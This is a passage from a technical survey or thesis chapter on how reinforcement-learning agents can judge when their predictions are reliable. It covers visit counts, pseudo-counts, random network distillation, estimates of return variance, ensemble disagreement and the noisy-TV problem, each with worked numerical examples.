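The guarantee requires many samples. By the formula, checking 100 predictors, each to within 10 percentage points and with 90% confidence for the whole set, takes about 6,600 sampled states, each with its own rollouts. In Mountain Car, a simple benchmark in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, tightening the accuracy from 5% to 1% raised the number of rollouts per state from roughly a thousand to ten thousand. In Puddle World, where rewards vary much more, the number rose from roughly a hundred thousand to a million. The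 procedure used 10 to 100 times more rollouts than strictly necessary, so it could be made more efficient. Even so, researchers can use it to audit a predictor in simulation, but a robot could not run it while working.

More recently, *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) described a way to calibrate predictions using one-step errors in recorded data. The method groups states by their predicted value and adjusts the predictions until the average error in each group is zero. For instance, if the states with a prediction of 20 have TD errors that average +1, then 20 is too low for that group on average. But the method treats states with the same prediction alike, so errors within a group can cancel out. If a group contains two states with average TD errors of +0.5 and −0.5, the group's average is zero and both predictions stay wrong.

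*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) describes a method that first learns to estimate the value error from a sample of on-policy data. It then groups states by that estimated error, so two states with the same prediction can receive different corrections.

The paper also proposes two checks that don't require the true value error. The user first tests the estimated errors against held-out on-policy data and sees whether they improve as the sample grows. The user then compares how well the two ways of grouping states predict the one-step error on fresh off-policy data. If grouping by estimated error consistently predicts better, that supports using the method. But the second check can miss mistakes that depend on situations absent from the data, because it relies on one-step errors in off-policy data.

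## Visit counts and familiarity

An agent learns its predictions from experience, so it has little reason to trust a prediction in a situation it has rarely met. Suppose the agent predicts only the next reading of the motor that draws 0 or 4 amps at random, by averaging the readings so far. After n visits, the average typically misses the true mean of 2 amps by 2/√n, which is 2 amps after one visit, 0.63 after ten and 0.28 after fifty. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, trace most of the theory of exploration back to this square-root rule, and therefore to the visit count.

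Unlike UDE, a count can also warn the agent before any prediction fails. For example, a robot still in the corridor can look up the next room's count and find that it is 0. U can give the same early warning, but the agent needs a separate U for each prediction, with a starting value in the right units. It needs only one count per state for all the predictions it makes there.

### Learning to predict the number 1

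Sherstan and colleagues suggested that a GVF with a constant cumulant could track visits, and Sherstan's thesis gives the simplest version. The cumulant is always 1, the discount is 0, and the estimate starts at 0. For a linear predictor with weights w and features φ, the TD error is

δ = 1 − w·φ

If the agent keeps a table with one entry per state, each visit moves that state's entry a fraction α (the step size) of the remaining distance to 1, so the entry after n visits is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With a step size of 0.1, the entry is 0.10 after one visit, 0.65 after ten and 0.99 after fifty. After that it barely changes, so 500 visits give nearly the same value as 50. This hardly matters if the agent only needs to know whether a state is new.

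*DORA The Explorer* (Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein, 2018) reverses this setup. Its estimate starts at 1 and learns the constant 0, so after n visits it equals (1 − α)ⁿ, and taking the logarithm to base 1 − α gives the exact count. The paper then raises the discount above 0, which makes the estimate in one state depend on the estimates in the states that follow. In a tree with many end points, visiting each end point once then adds only about one to the count at the root, even though the agent passes through the root every time. This suits long-range predictions, because each pass through the root tests only one of the paths onward.

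### New combinations of familiar features

A table is practical only in a small world. Most agents describe a situation by features that many situations share, and the simple count then measures familiarity with features, not with states. Suppose a robot has four features: corridor, room, lit and dark. It has often been in lit corridors and dark rooms. "Corridor" and "lit" have always occurred together, so their weights rise together and settle at 0.5 each, as do the weights of "room" and "dark". Both familiar situations score 1, as they should. But a dark corridor, which the robot has never entered, also scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

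Sherstan notes a related fault in the measure, which overcounts features that never change. Many predictors include a feature that always equals 1. If the robot has thoroughly learned nine states, each with this constant and one feature of its own, the constant's weight settles at 0.9 and the other weights at 0.1. The measure then gives a tenth state a value of 0.9 before the robot has ever been there.

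A separate entry for every combination would fix both faults but cause a worse one, since nearly every count would be 0. A robot with a camera, for example, almost never receives the same image twice. Experience of one situation therefore has to count partly towards similar ones, and the methods below differ mainly in how they measure similarity. Researchers built most of them to encourage exploration by giving the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. A high game score shows that a measure leads agents to new places, but this is only indirect evidence that it can identify unreliable predictions.

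### Pseudo-counts from a density model

Bellemare and colleagues start from a density model, which gives each observation a probability based on what the agent has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of an observation now, and ρ′ its probability after the model has learned from one more occurrence. If the model kept real counts, with N occurrences among n observations, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

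N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more occurrence raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2. If it raises the probability only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is 196, because a model whose prediction barely changes has already learned from many similar observations. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) applies the formula to a model that keeps one tally per label, with every tally starting at 1, and gets the true count plus one.

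The researchers compared pseudo-counts with real visits in *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. Their agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost 0 at the first crossing, grew roughly in line with later crossings, and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. The agent actually visited the start about 140,000 times and the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures, and their ratio was wrong too. The far side's pseudo-count even rose slightly while the chicken stood waiting, because the two scenes have parts in common. Such pseudo-counts can rank states by familiarity, but a rule such as "trust after 50 visits" would have to be retuned for each density model.

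They worked well as an exploration bonus. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards. With the bonus, the agent learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames.

The density model determines what counts as similar. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues, 2017) builds it from the predictor's own features and treats each feature as independent of the others. After three observations of the features (0, 1, 0), the model sensibly gives the unseen (1, 1, 0) a higher probability, about 0.10, than the unseen (1, 0, 1), about 0.002. However, treating features as independent brings back the problem of the dark corridor. If the robot has been in lit corridors and dark rooms equally often, every feature has probability one half, so a dark corridor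 gets the same pseudo-count as a lit one even though the robot has never been in a dark corridor.

A richer model, such as the neural network used in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), can represent which features occur together. Such models are awkward to use for counting because the formula requires proper probabilities that rise with every repetition. The model must also train exactly once on each visit, which rules out many standard training methods.

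### Counts from the successor representation

The successor representation is a set of predictions, one for each state, of how often the agent will be in that state from now on, with later visits discounted. Each prediction is a GVF whose cumulant is 1 in its own state and 0 elsewhere. Since the agent is always in exactly one state, the cumulants add up to 1 at every step, and the fully learned predictions add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95.

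Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2018), in *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation*, use this sum while the agent is still learning. If all the predictions start at 0, the sum rises towards 20 as the agent gains experience, so a low sum indicates an unfamiliar state. When the predictions are stored in a table, this is equivalent to Sherstan's prediction of the constant 1 with a discount above 0.

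To analyse the sum, Machado and colleagues add one imaginary transition out of each state that leads nowhere. If the agent has visited every state n times, the sum is then 1/(1 − γn/(n + 1)). With γ = 0.95 that is 1 before any visits, 7.3 after ten and 16.8 after a hundred. For uneven visits they prove that

γ/(n + 1) − γ²/(1 − γ) ≤ (1 + γ) − sum ≤ γ/(n + 1)

The two limits are only 0.011 apart when γ = 0.1, but 18 apart when γ = 0.95. The term that contains the count never exceeds 0.95 in the second case, so the theorem gives little assurance at the discounts that agents commonly use. Measurements in RiverSwim, a test world with six states, are more encouraging, because the sum did grow with the number of visits.

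The bonus raised the average return in RiverSwim from about 25,000 to 1.2 million. In a second small world, SixArms, the average rose from about 250,000 to 1.05 million, but with a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.3 million. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent averaged 1,395 points after 100 million frames, while the same basic network without the bonus and its supporting parts averaged 0. On another Atari game, *Gravitar*, the plain network scored higher, 1,078 to 457.

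### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measure familiarity without a count. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ trains to reproduce the target's output on everything the agent observes. The measure is the remaining error:

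‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output is meaningless, but it is always the same for a given input, and the predictor is capable of matching it. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, noise, a model that lacks information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best weights. Their design removes noise and lack of capacity, so a large error mostly indicates too little data. They checked this by training the predictor on a mixture of images of handwritten zeros and one other digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the mixture grew. In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target even on inputs unlike any it had seen, which would make the measure useless. The digit test suggests that ordinary training does not produce such a predictor.

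On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND averaged 8,152 points after about two billion frames, compared with 2,497 for the same learner without a bonus. An agent whose bonus came from errors in predicting what would happen next scored only 400. It shuttled between two rooms, because the game sometimes repeated an action at random and the agent could never predict which room it would end up in. RND needs a great deal of experience, though. In Machado and colleagues' comparison, it had reached only 525 points after 100 million frames.

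Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks, RND's expected squared error is proportional to the variance among an ensemble of separately initialised networks, which is another sign of unfamiliarity. In practice, networks are finite and implementation details matter. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) replaces the single random target with several and adds a safeguard that keeps the networks able to learn. Both changes proved important for reliable exploration.

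An RND error has no natural unit, so a designer has to decide how large is too large. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trains a robot policy, compares each error with the mean and spread of earlier ones. It flags a state as novel if its error is more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, which is roughly the most novel tenth of states if the errors follow a bell curve. Each new error is capped and added to the running statistics only after the comparison, so that a burst of novel states cannot inflate the mean and spread used to detect it. Because the threshold is still relative, it will flag some states even in a building the robot knows thoroughly, and after the robot has spent long enough in an unfamiliar building, large errors will count as normal.

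### Counting with coin flips

Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, recover a real count from a neural network. At every visit the agent flips d coins, scores each as +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict the scores from the state. Coin flips are unpredictable, so the network does best by giving the average of the flips that went with that state, and this average shrinks as visits accumulate. With one coin and three visits, the average is 1 or −1 with probability ¼ and ⅓ or −⅓ with probability ¾. Its expected square is ¼ + ¾ × 1/9 = 1/3. After n visits it is 1/n, so for a network output f(s)

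(1/d)‖f(s)‖² ≈ 1/n

More coins make the estimate steadier. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws its random targets from a normal distribution instead of coin flips. Its analysis assumes that the targets for different states are independent, which may not be true for similar states.

Lobel and colleagues also ran one of the few direct checks of estimated visit counts against true counts. An agent explored a 42-by-42 grid for 100,000 steps and saw only images of it, while the researchers recorded every visit. The coin-flip estimates were accurate. Pseudo-counts from a neural density model gave the same bonus to states with one visit and states with 25. RND's errors followed the right trend but were much more scattered, and they fell too steeply in states with many visits.

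The basic coin-flip method is dangerous for judging reliability because it tends to make the states least like the training data look the most familiar. In these states, the network tends to output values near 0, which the formula turns into an enormous count. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that an unseen state starts with a count of about 1.

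### Recent comparisons in language models

Since 2025 researchers have applied these measures to language models that learn to reason, where the "state" is a piece of text. *Count Counts* (2025) used coin-flip counts in this way. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) compared three measures directly, by rewarding a small model for correct solutions unlike its earlier ones. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

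| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No novelty measure | 45.63 |
| No novelty measure, four times as many steps | 47.28 |
| Distance to the nearest earlier solutions | 47.37 |
| Elliptical measure | 48.06 |
| RND | 48.93 |

All three beat the standard method, but the distance measure barely beat training for longer. The differences are small, so their ranking is tentative.

The elliptical measure handles the dark corridor better. It is √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where Σ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past experience. In a table of states, it equals 1/√(n + 1), where n is the state's visit count. After 50 visits each to lit corridors and dark rooms, it is 0.14 for those two combinations and 1.0 for a dark corridor, which the robot has not yet visited. If the robot also makes 50 visits to lit rooms, the value for a dark corridor drops to 0.24, because a linear predictor can then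 predict the dark corridor from the other three cases. That prediction is sound if the effects of place and lighting add up, but not if something special happens in dark corridors.

Exact counts have the opposite problem with text, because they treat a reworded idea as new. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, studied a tree search in which a language model tries out lines of reasoning and the search favors those with few visits. In one example, the search had explored a derivation eight times. A reworded version and a different approach each had a count of 1, so the search treated them as equally new. Zhang and colleagues replaced the exact counts with coin-flip counts over the model's internal representations, so that visits to one version also count toward its rewordings. Changing only the counts during the search raised average accuracy on five mathematics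 benchmarks by 3.79 percentage points for one model and 2.71 for another.

A simpler option is to count neighbours. *SUN* (2026) counts the similar samples in the agent's stored experience and updates the count whenever a new sample arrives, so looking it up later takes almost no computation. The designer still has to choose how similar two samples must be to count as neighbours.

### Time since the last visit

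A robot that visited a storeroom 500 times last month may find it rearranged today, but its visit count will still be 500. Sherstan therefore treats the time since the last visit as a separate measure, and suggests tracking it with a fading trace over the features. If the trace resets to 1 at each visit and otherwise shrinks by 1% per step, it is 0.37 after 100 steps without a visit and below 0.01 after 500. The right decay rate depends on how quickly the world changes. An agent can also track how long ago it last followed a particular policy.

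Dyna-Q+, an algorithm from 1990, based its exploration bonus on elapsed time before visit counts became common for this purpose. It adds κ√τ to the reward for an action, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state and κ is a small constant. This bonus grows until the agent tries the action there again, whereas a count-based bonus only shrinks.

Checking can reduce how often an agent reaches its goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ran Dyna-Q+ and the same algorithm without the bonus for 3,000 steps in a maze whose open path moved partway through. Without the bonus, the agent reached the goal an average of 42.2 times before the change and 9.8 times after it. With the bonus, it reached the goal 37.4 and 9.6 times. The bonus therefore lowered the average by about five before the change and brought no measurable benefit after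 it, although Sutton and Barto's textbook shows Dyna-Q+ recovering faster after such a change.

Old experience can also mislead an agent in a world that never changes, because learning in one state can overwrite what the agent learned in another. Suppose states A and B share one feature, and each also has a feature of its own. The motor's next reading is always 2 amps in A and 10 amps in B. The agent first learns A, which sets the shared weight and A's own weight to 1 each. It then spends a long time in B, which raises the shared weight to 5.5 and B's own weight to 4.5. It now predicts 5.5 + 1 = 6.5 amps for A, more than three times the correct value.

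Sherstan's constant-cumulant count moves in the wrong direction here. For A, it rises from 1 after the agent has learned A to 1.25 after the stay in B, because B has raised the weight they share. The time since the last visit to A would reveal the problem. The change in the shared weights since that visit would be a closer measure, because a robot that is switched off for a week forgets nothing, even if its surroundings change in the meantime.

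### Noise and relevance

After 10,000 visits to the random motor, the agent's average is within about 0.02 amps of the true mean, but it still misses every reading by 2 amps. The high count is a good reason to trust the average as an estimate of the mean, but not as a forecast of the next reading. Sherstan's grid-world robot had the same difficulty in a corner it visited often, where one wall kept changing colour. If the motor's readings varied ten times as much, the agent would also need a hundred times as many visits to estimate the mean as accurately, so no single visit threshold suits every prediction.

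Zanger and colleagues show mathematically that the ensemble variance RND matches depends on which inputs the networks trained on, not on the values they learned to predict. For the same inputs, the variance is the same whether the target is a constant or the result of a coin toss.

Noise in the inputs can make a familiar situation look new. Each frame of television static differs from all the earlier ones, so an agent could watch for hours and still find the screen unfamiliar. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes this weakness in measures that compare the current state with a memory of earlier ones. These measures tend to give large bonuses to random or uninformative states early on, when the memory holds little.

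An agent may also have visited a state often without trying the action it needs to make a prediction about. A cart that has passed a junction 1,000 times and always turned right has a visit count of 1,000, but no evidence about what happens when it turns left. Counting each action separately solves this for the first step. Predicting further ahead also requires experience of the states that the left turn leads to, which Choshen and colleagues' discounted version tries to include.

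A count's relevance also depends on the features used to compute it. Martin and colleagues argue that an agent should compute its counts from the features it uses for prediction, since a designer chose them because they matter to the outcome. A count over raw images might treat a freshly painted corridor as a new place. But a count based on the predictor's features misses whatever those features leave out. If a robot has climbed a ramp 500 times while empty, and none of its features records the load, its count is still 500 the first time it climbs with a full load. Similarly, a language model can recognise a person's name but lack the fact a user asks about.

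## Variance of the target and disagreement between estimates

A prediction can miss its target because the target is noisy or because the agent has learned too little, and the agent needs a separate measure for each cause. The usual measure of noise is the variance of the return, the average squared difference between the returns that follow a state and their mean. The agent can measure its ignorance by training several estimators on its experience and checking how far they disagree.

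### A recursion for the variance of the return

An agent could collect many complete returns from a state and compute their variance, but it would have to wait for each return to arrive. Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, show how to learn the variance one step at a time. The derivation starts from the gap between a return and its prediction. Since Gₜ = Cₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, adding and subtracting γV(Sₜ₊₁) gives

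Gₜ − V(Sₜ) = δₜ + γ(Gₜ₊₁ − V(Sₜ₊₁))

The whole gap is therefore the TD error of this step plus the discounted gap from the next state onwards. Squaring the right-hand side produces δₜ², the squared later gap times γ², and a cross term that multiplies the two gaps together. If V is the true value function, the later gap averages zero from every next state, whatever happened on the way there, so the cross term averages zero as well. What remains is

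Var(s) = E[δₜ² + γ²Var(Sₜ₊₁)]

where E is the average over everything that can follow state s. This equation has the same form as the one for an ordinary prediction. A second GVF can therefore learn the variance, with the squared TD error as its cumulant and γ² as its discount:

Var(Sₜ) ← Var(Sₜ) + α(δₜ² + γ²Var(Sₜ₊₁) − Var(Sₜ))

Suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward, and B ends the task with a reward of 0 or 10, equally often. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 5 for B and 4.5 for A. The TD error in B is −5 or +5, so the variance of the return from B is 25. The TD error in A is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 4.5 = 0, so the variance of the return from A is 0 + 0.81 × 25 = 20.25. Calculating it directly gives the same result, because the return from A is either 0 or 9, both 4.5 from the mean, and 4.5² = 20.25.

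The expected squared TD error U, described earlier, follows the same update with a discount of 0. U settles at 25 in B but at 0 in A, even though the return from A is never 4.5. For the motor that draws 0 or 4 amps at random, U is 4 and the variance of the return is 4/(1 − 0.81), or about 21. A typical return is therefore about 4.6 above or below the mean of 20.

The full method estimates the variance of the λ-return, a learning target that replaces part of the future signal with the agent's own estimates. The number λ, from 0 to 1, sets how much of the real signal remains, and the discount in the recursion becomes γ²λ². The target is the ordinary return when λ = 1 and uses only one step of the real signal when λ = 0, in which case the method reduces to U.

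### When the predictions are wrong

The derivation assumes a correct value function, which a learning agent does not have. Sherstan proves that the resulting error in the variance estimate is at most 3ε if the squared value error in a state and the discounted sum of the cross terms that no longer cancel are both at most ε.

An error in the prediction for one state can distort the variance estimate for another. Suppose the agent predicts 7 for B, which is 2 too high, and 4.5 for A, which is correct. The TD error in B is then −7 or +3, with an average square of 29. The step from A to B has a TD error of 0.9 × 7 − 4.5 = 1.8. The variance estimate for A therefore becomes 1.8² + 0.81 × 29 = 26.7 instead of 20.25.

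In other cases, a large value error barely changes the variance estimate. If every prediction for the steady motor is too high by 5, the TD error is −0.5 and the variance estimate is 0.25/0.19, or about 1.3, which is still close to the true variance of 0.

### Direct and second-moment methods

Earlier methods reached the variance indirectly. They learned the second moment M(s), which is the average squared return, and subtracted the squared prediction: Var(s) = M(s) − V(s)². The second moment has its own recursion:

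M(s) = E[Cₜ₊₁² + 2γCₜ₊₁V(Sₜ₊₁) + γ²M(Sₜ₊₁)]

In the example, M is 50 for B and 40.5 for A, and 40.5 − 4.5² again gives 20.25. The two methods agree when the estimates are perfect.

They differ while the agent is still learning, because the second-moment method subtracts one changing estimate from another. If the prediction for B has reached 5 but M has only reached 20, the estimated variance is 20 − 25 = −5, which is impossible. The problem is worse when returns are large. If the return from B were 1,000 or 1,010, the variance would still be 25, but M would be about 1,010,050, and an error of 1% in M would be about 400 times the variance. Sherstan and colleagues mention a simulated helicopter that loses a million points when it crashes, and doubt that estimating a second moment is feasible there.

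They compared the methods on a chain of four states in which every step gives a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1. They varied the step sizes of the two learners and ran each setting 30 times. The table shows the average total change in the variance estimates over one pass along the chain, so a large number means an unsteady estimate.

| Setting | Second-moment method | Direct method |
|---|---|---|
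| Equal step sizes | 0.00415 | 0.00415 |
| Prediction learns with a step size ten times larger | 0.143 | 0.00387 |
| Variance learns with a step size ten times larger | 0.142 | 0.0419 |
| Prediction fixed at the true values | 0.0166 | 0.00381 |
| An algorithm sets each step size separately | 0.0752 | 0.00884 |

With equal step sizes, the two methods behaved almost identically. When the prediction learned faster, the second-moment estimate first dropped well below zero, while the direct estimate rose smoothly to the right value. When the variance learned faster, both overshot, the second-moment method by more. The fourth row is perhaps the most surprising, since perfect predictions should have helped both methods. The second-moment method is stable because its errors cancel when both learners move together, and holding one learner fixed removes that cancellation.

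A further test, in a more complicated world, added persistent random errors to the predictions. The second-moment estimates were closer to the truth on average but fluctuated much more, while the direct estimates tended to be too high. The direct method had the smaller error when both bias and fluctuation were counted. In off-policy learning, the two methods did equally well at estimating the variance under the policy being evaluated. These tests used small worlds with a separate table entry for every state. In Sherstan's thesis, the direct method also performed significantly better with a linear predictor, which is closer to what a robot would use.

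*Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Peng, 2026) proves how many steps are enough to learn the mean and the variance together from a single stream of data. Let H = 1/(1 − γ), let μ be the long-run share of time that the agent spends in its least visited state, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. For on-policy learning, a number of steps proportional to H³/(με²) is enough to estimate every mean within ε of its true value, ignoring logarithmic factors and the additional steps needed to reach every state. For the variance, H³ is replaced by H⁵. With γ = 0.9, H³ is 1,000 and H⁵ is 100,000.

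Much of that gap comes from the units. The return can be as large as H, and its variance as large as H²/4. If the designer asks for the same accuracy as a fraction of these maximums, both requirements grow in proportion to H. Peng also shows that the rate for the mean is close to the best possible, whereas the rate for the variance has only been shown to be sufficient. The guarantee covers the second-moment method with a safeguard that replaces impossible values, such as −5, with the nearest possible ones. It does not cover the direct method.

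### Why noise matters more for risk than for trust

As with the random motor, an agent that has visited B often can know the mean well even though the variance there stays at 25. If the agent averages the outcomes and knows its visit count n, it can roughly estimate how far off the average may be as √(Var/n).

This calculation fails for an agent that learns with a fixed step size, because its latest experiences always keep some weight. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for B keeps fluctuating around 5 by about 1.15, however often the agent returns. In this case noise limits how far the average can be trusted, but a measure of convergence would show the problem more directly.

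Sherstan therefore sees the main use of variance in choosing between policies. Suppose one way of driving always earns a return of 10. A faster way earns 12 on nineteen trips out of twenty and −28 on the other, when there is an accident. Both average 10, so an agent that considers only expected return has no reason to prefer either. The variance is 0 for the first and 76 for the second, so a cautious agent can use it to choose the first.

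However, a cautious agent cannot use the variance to distinguish a possible accident from a possible windfall. A third policy that earns 8 on nineteen trips and 48 on the twentieth also has a mean of 10 and a variance of 76, but its rare outcome is unusually good. To tell the two cases apart, the agent must learn more of the distribution, such as its quantiles, which are the values below which given shares of the outcomes fall.

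### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of estimators that learn the same prediction. Each neural network starts from different random weights and usually receives the data in a different order. In some versions, each network also trains on its own random sample of the data, which is called bootstrapping. The networks' outputs converge where data are plentiful, because every network has to fit the same points. Where data are thin, the outputs still depend largely on the random starting weights.

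Suppose five networks have each learned about B from thousands of visits, and all predict about 5. For a state C that the agent has never entered, they predict −1, 2, 4, 6 and 9. The mean is 4 and the variance between networks is 11.6. A few visits to C would bring the five predictions closer together, even if the outcomes were random, because each network is trained toward the same average. Disagreement can also shrink without any visit to C if the networks can infer its value from similar states, and a count of visits to C would not show this.

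The networks may share all their data and differ only through chance events in training, so it is not obvious that their disagreement measures ignorance. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) examines this question for networks that classify inputs. It measures ignorance as the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If one network gives heads a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the measured ignorance is 0.53 bits. If both networks predict 50%, the measured ignorance is zero, as one would want when they have learned that the coin is fair.

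Jain and Bates then measured how much of the disagreement came from the data and how much from the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. To imitate the effect of having collected other data, they gave the training examples many different sets of random weights and trained an ensemble on each version. Across their tasks, the seed accounted for most of the ignorance. An ordinary ensemble, in which all networks share the same data, captured that part.

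The result helps explain why ordinary ensembles work well, because training the networks on the same data removes only the smaller part of their disagreement. It also means that the measure depends on how the designer trains the networks. Choosing the starting weights differently could change the disagreement even if the agent's experience stayed the same. The mathematical link between disagreement and ignorance assumes a large amount of data and a model that can represent the truth, and the experiments used fixed labels. In TD learning, each network's target instead contains an estimate of the next state's value, which adds further problems.

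### Splitting the total variance

Disagreement about averages says nothing about noise. To measure both, each network can learn several quantiles of the return. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, describe the standard split, which takes the variance over all the quantiles of all the networks and divides it in two:

- Noise: average each quantile over the networks, then take the variance across the quantiles.
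- Ignorance: take the variance between the networks for each quantile, then average across the quantiles.

The two parts add up exactly to the total. The table shows three cases in which two networks each predict a low and a high outcome.

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Noise | Ignorance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 and 10 | 4 and 14 | 25 | 4 | 29 |

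In the first row, the networks all predict that the outcome is random. In the second, each network predicts a different outcome with certainty. The total variance is the same in both rows, but more experience would help only in the second case.

The split measures how far the networks agree, but they can agree on a wrong prediction. If both predict 4 and 14 for state B, the measured ignorance is 0, although their shared mean of 9 is too high by 4. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues reduce this weakness by starting from the average squared gap between prediction and target instead of the spread of the predictions. For a prediction of 9 and outcomes of 0 or 10, that average is (81 + 1)/2 = 41. Subtracting the noise of 25 leaves 16, which is the square of the error in the mean. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the noise. For predictions further ahead, the target also contains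 the agent's own estimate for the next state, so an error shared by both estimates can still go undetected.

### The noisy-TV problem

Confusing noise with ignorance does the most harm when an agent uses its prediction errors to decide where to go. For example, an agent might earn a bonus equal to its squared prediction error. A new corridor always gives a reading of 10, and the agent starts with an estimate of 0 and a step size of 0.1. It earns a bonus of 100 on the first visit, but each visit reduces the next bonus by 19%, so after seven visits the bonus is below 23. If the agent pulls a lever that gives 0 or 10 at random, it earns an average bonus of 25 forever, even after it has learned that the mean is 5. The agent will eventually prefer the lever to the corridor, and it may never reach the rooms beyond.

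Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television showing random static and stays in front of it forever. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on with a remote control. The second traps the agent more strongly because the agent can produce new noise at any time. The agent that shuttled between two rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* had a similar problem.

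*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* analyses a simple environment with a random display and an agent that is rewarded for surprising observations. The agent receives reward for keeping the display on even when it already knows how random the display is and learns nothing about the world. It still prefers to keep the display on as the discount factor approaches 1, so giving more weight to the distant future does not solve the problem.

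The same confusion affects what an agent learns from its memory. Many agents store past experiences and replay those with the largest TD errors most often, on the assumption that a large error means there is more to learn. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues point out that memories of a random event keep their large errors, so the agent keeps replaying them. They instead prioritize experiences for which the agent's ignorance is high relative to the noise.

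Dividing by the noise makes sense because a noisier observation reduces uncertainty less. Suppose the agent's uncertainty about each of two averages has a variance of 1. One observation with a noise variance of 1 reduces the first variance to 0.5, while one with a noise variance of 25 reduces the second only to 0.96. On 57 Atari games, agents whose replay was based on this principle outperformed agents that combined ensembles and quantiles with the usual error-based replay.

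A bonus for reducing ignorance should fade as the agent learns. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a bonus equal to the information gain, which is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its world works. This bonus converges to zero once the agent is sufficiently sure of the world's dynamics and rewards, however noisy they are. In practice, the agent has to approximate the information gain, for instance with an ensemble, and the approximation can fail in cases where the exact value would not.

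Avoiding all noise would also be a mistake, since a noisy passage may lead somewhere new. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) describes a bonus that rewards ignorance and subtracts a penalty for noise. Before calculating the penalty, the method reduces the noise by the ignorance shortly ahead. With all weights set to 1, if the noise is 25 on the method's scale and nothing ahead is unfamiliar, the penalty is ln(1 + 25), or about 3.3. If the ignorance ahead is 25 or more, the penalty is zero, so the agent has no reason to avoid a flickering doorway into an unexplored room.

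### False agreement between clusters of data

All these remedies depend on a good estimate of ignorance. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (September 2026), Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues tested how well ensembles estimate it. They trained ten networks to fit a curve with one input between 0 and 10. The data formed three tight clusters of 50 points each, with wide gaps between them. The networks disagreed very little in the gaps, even though their predictions there were inaccurate.

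Flexible networks can agree even where they have no data. If they fit nearly straight lines through the same two points, their predictions will almost match everywhere between those points, even if the true curve has a hump there.

A common remedy is a randomised prior, a fixed random function g added to each network's output, with a different g for each network. The trainable part learns to cancel g where there are data but need not do so elsewhere, so the different random functions should make the ensemble's predictions differ there. The usual choice for g is a neural network with random weights. In this test, however, such networks were almost straight lines over the whole range, so cancelling them at the clusters also cancelled them in between.

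Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced them with sums of cosine waves of random frequency. A length scale controls how quickly such a function changes. Its values at two inputs have a correlation of 0.61 if the inputs are one length scale apart, but only 0.01 if they are three apart. Data at one point therefore give almost no information about the function's value further away, so the ensemble stayed uncertain in the gaps between data points.

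They then used eight standard datasets and held out the middle third of each, along one input variable, as unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC in the table measures how well disagreement separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones on which the prediction was badly wrong. The last column gives the correlation between disagreement and error size across both kinds of input.

| Method | AUROC | Correlation with error |
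|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random-network priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

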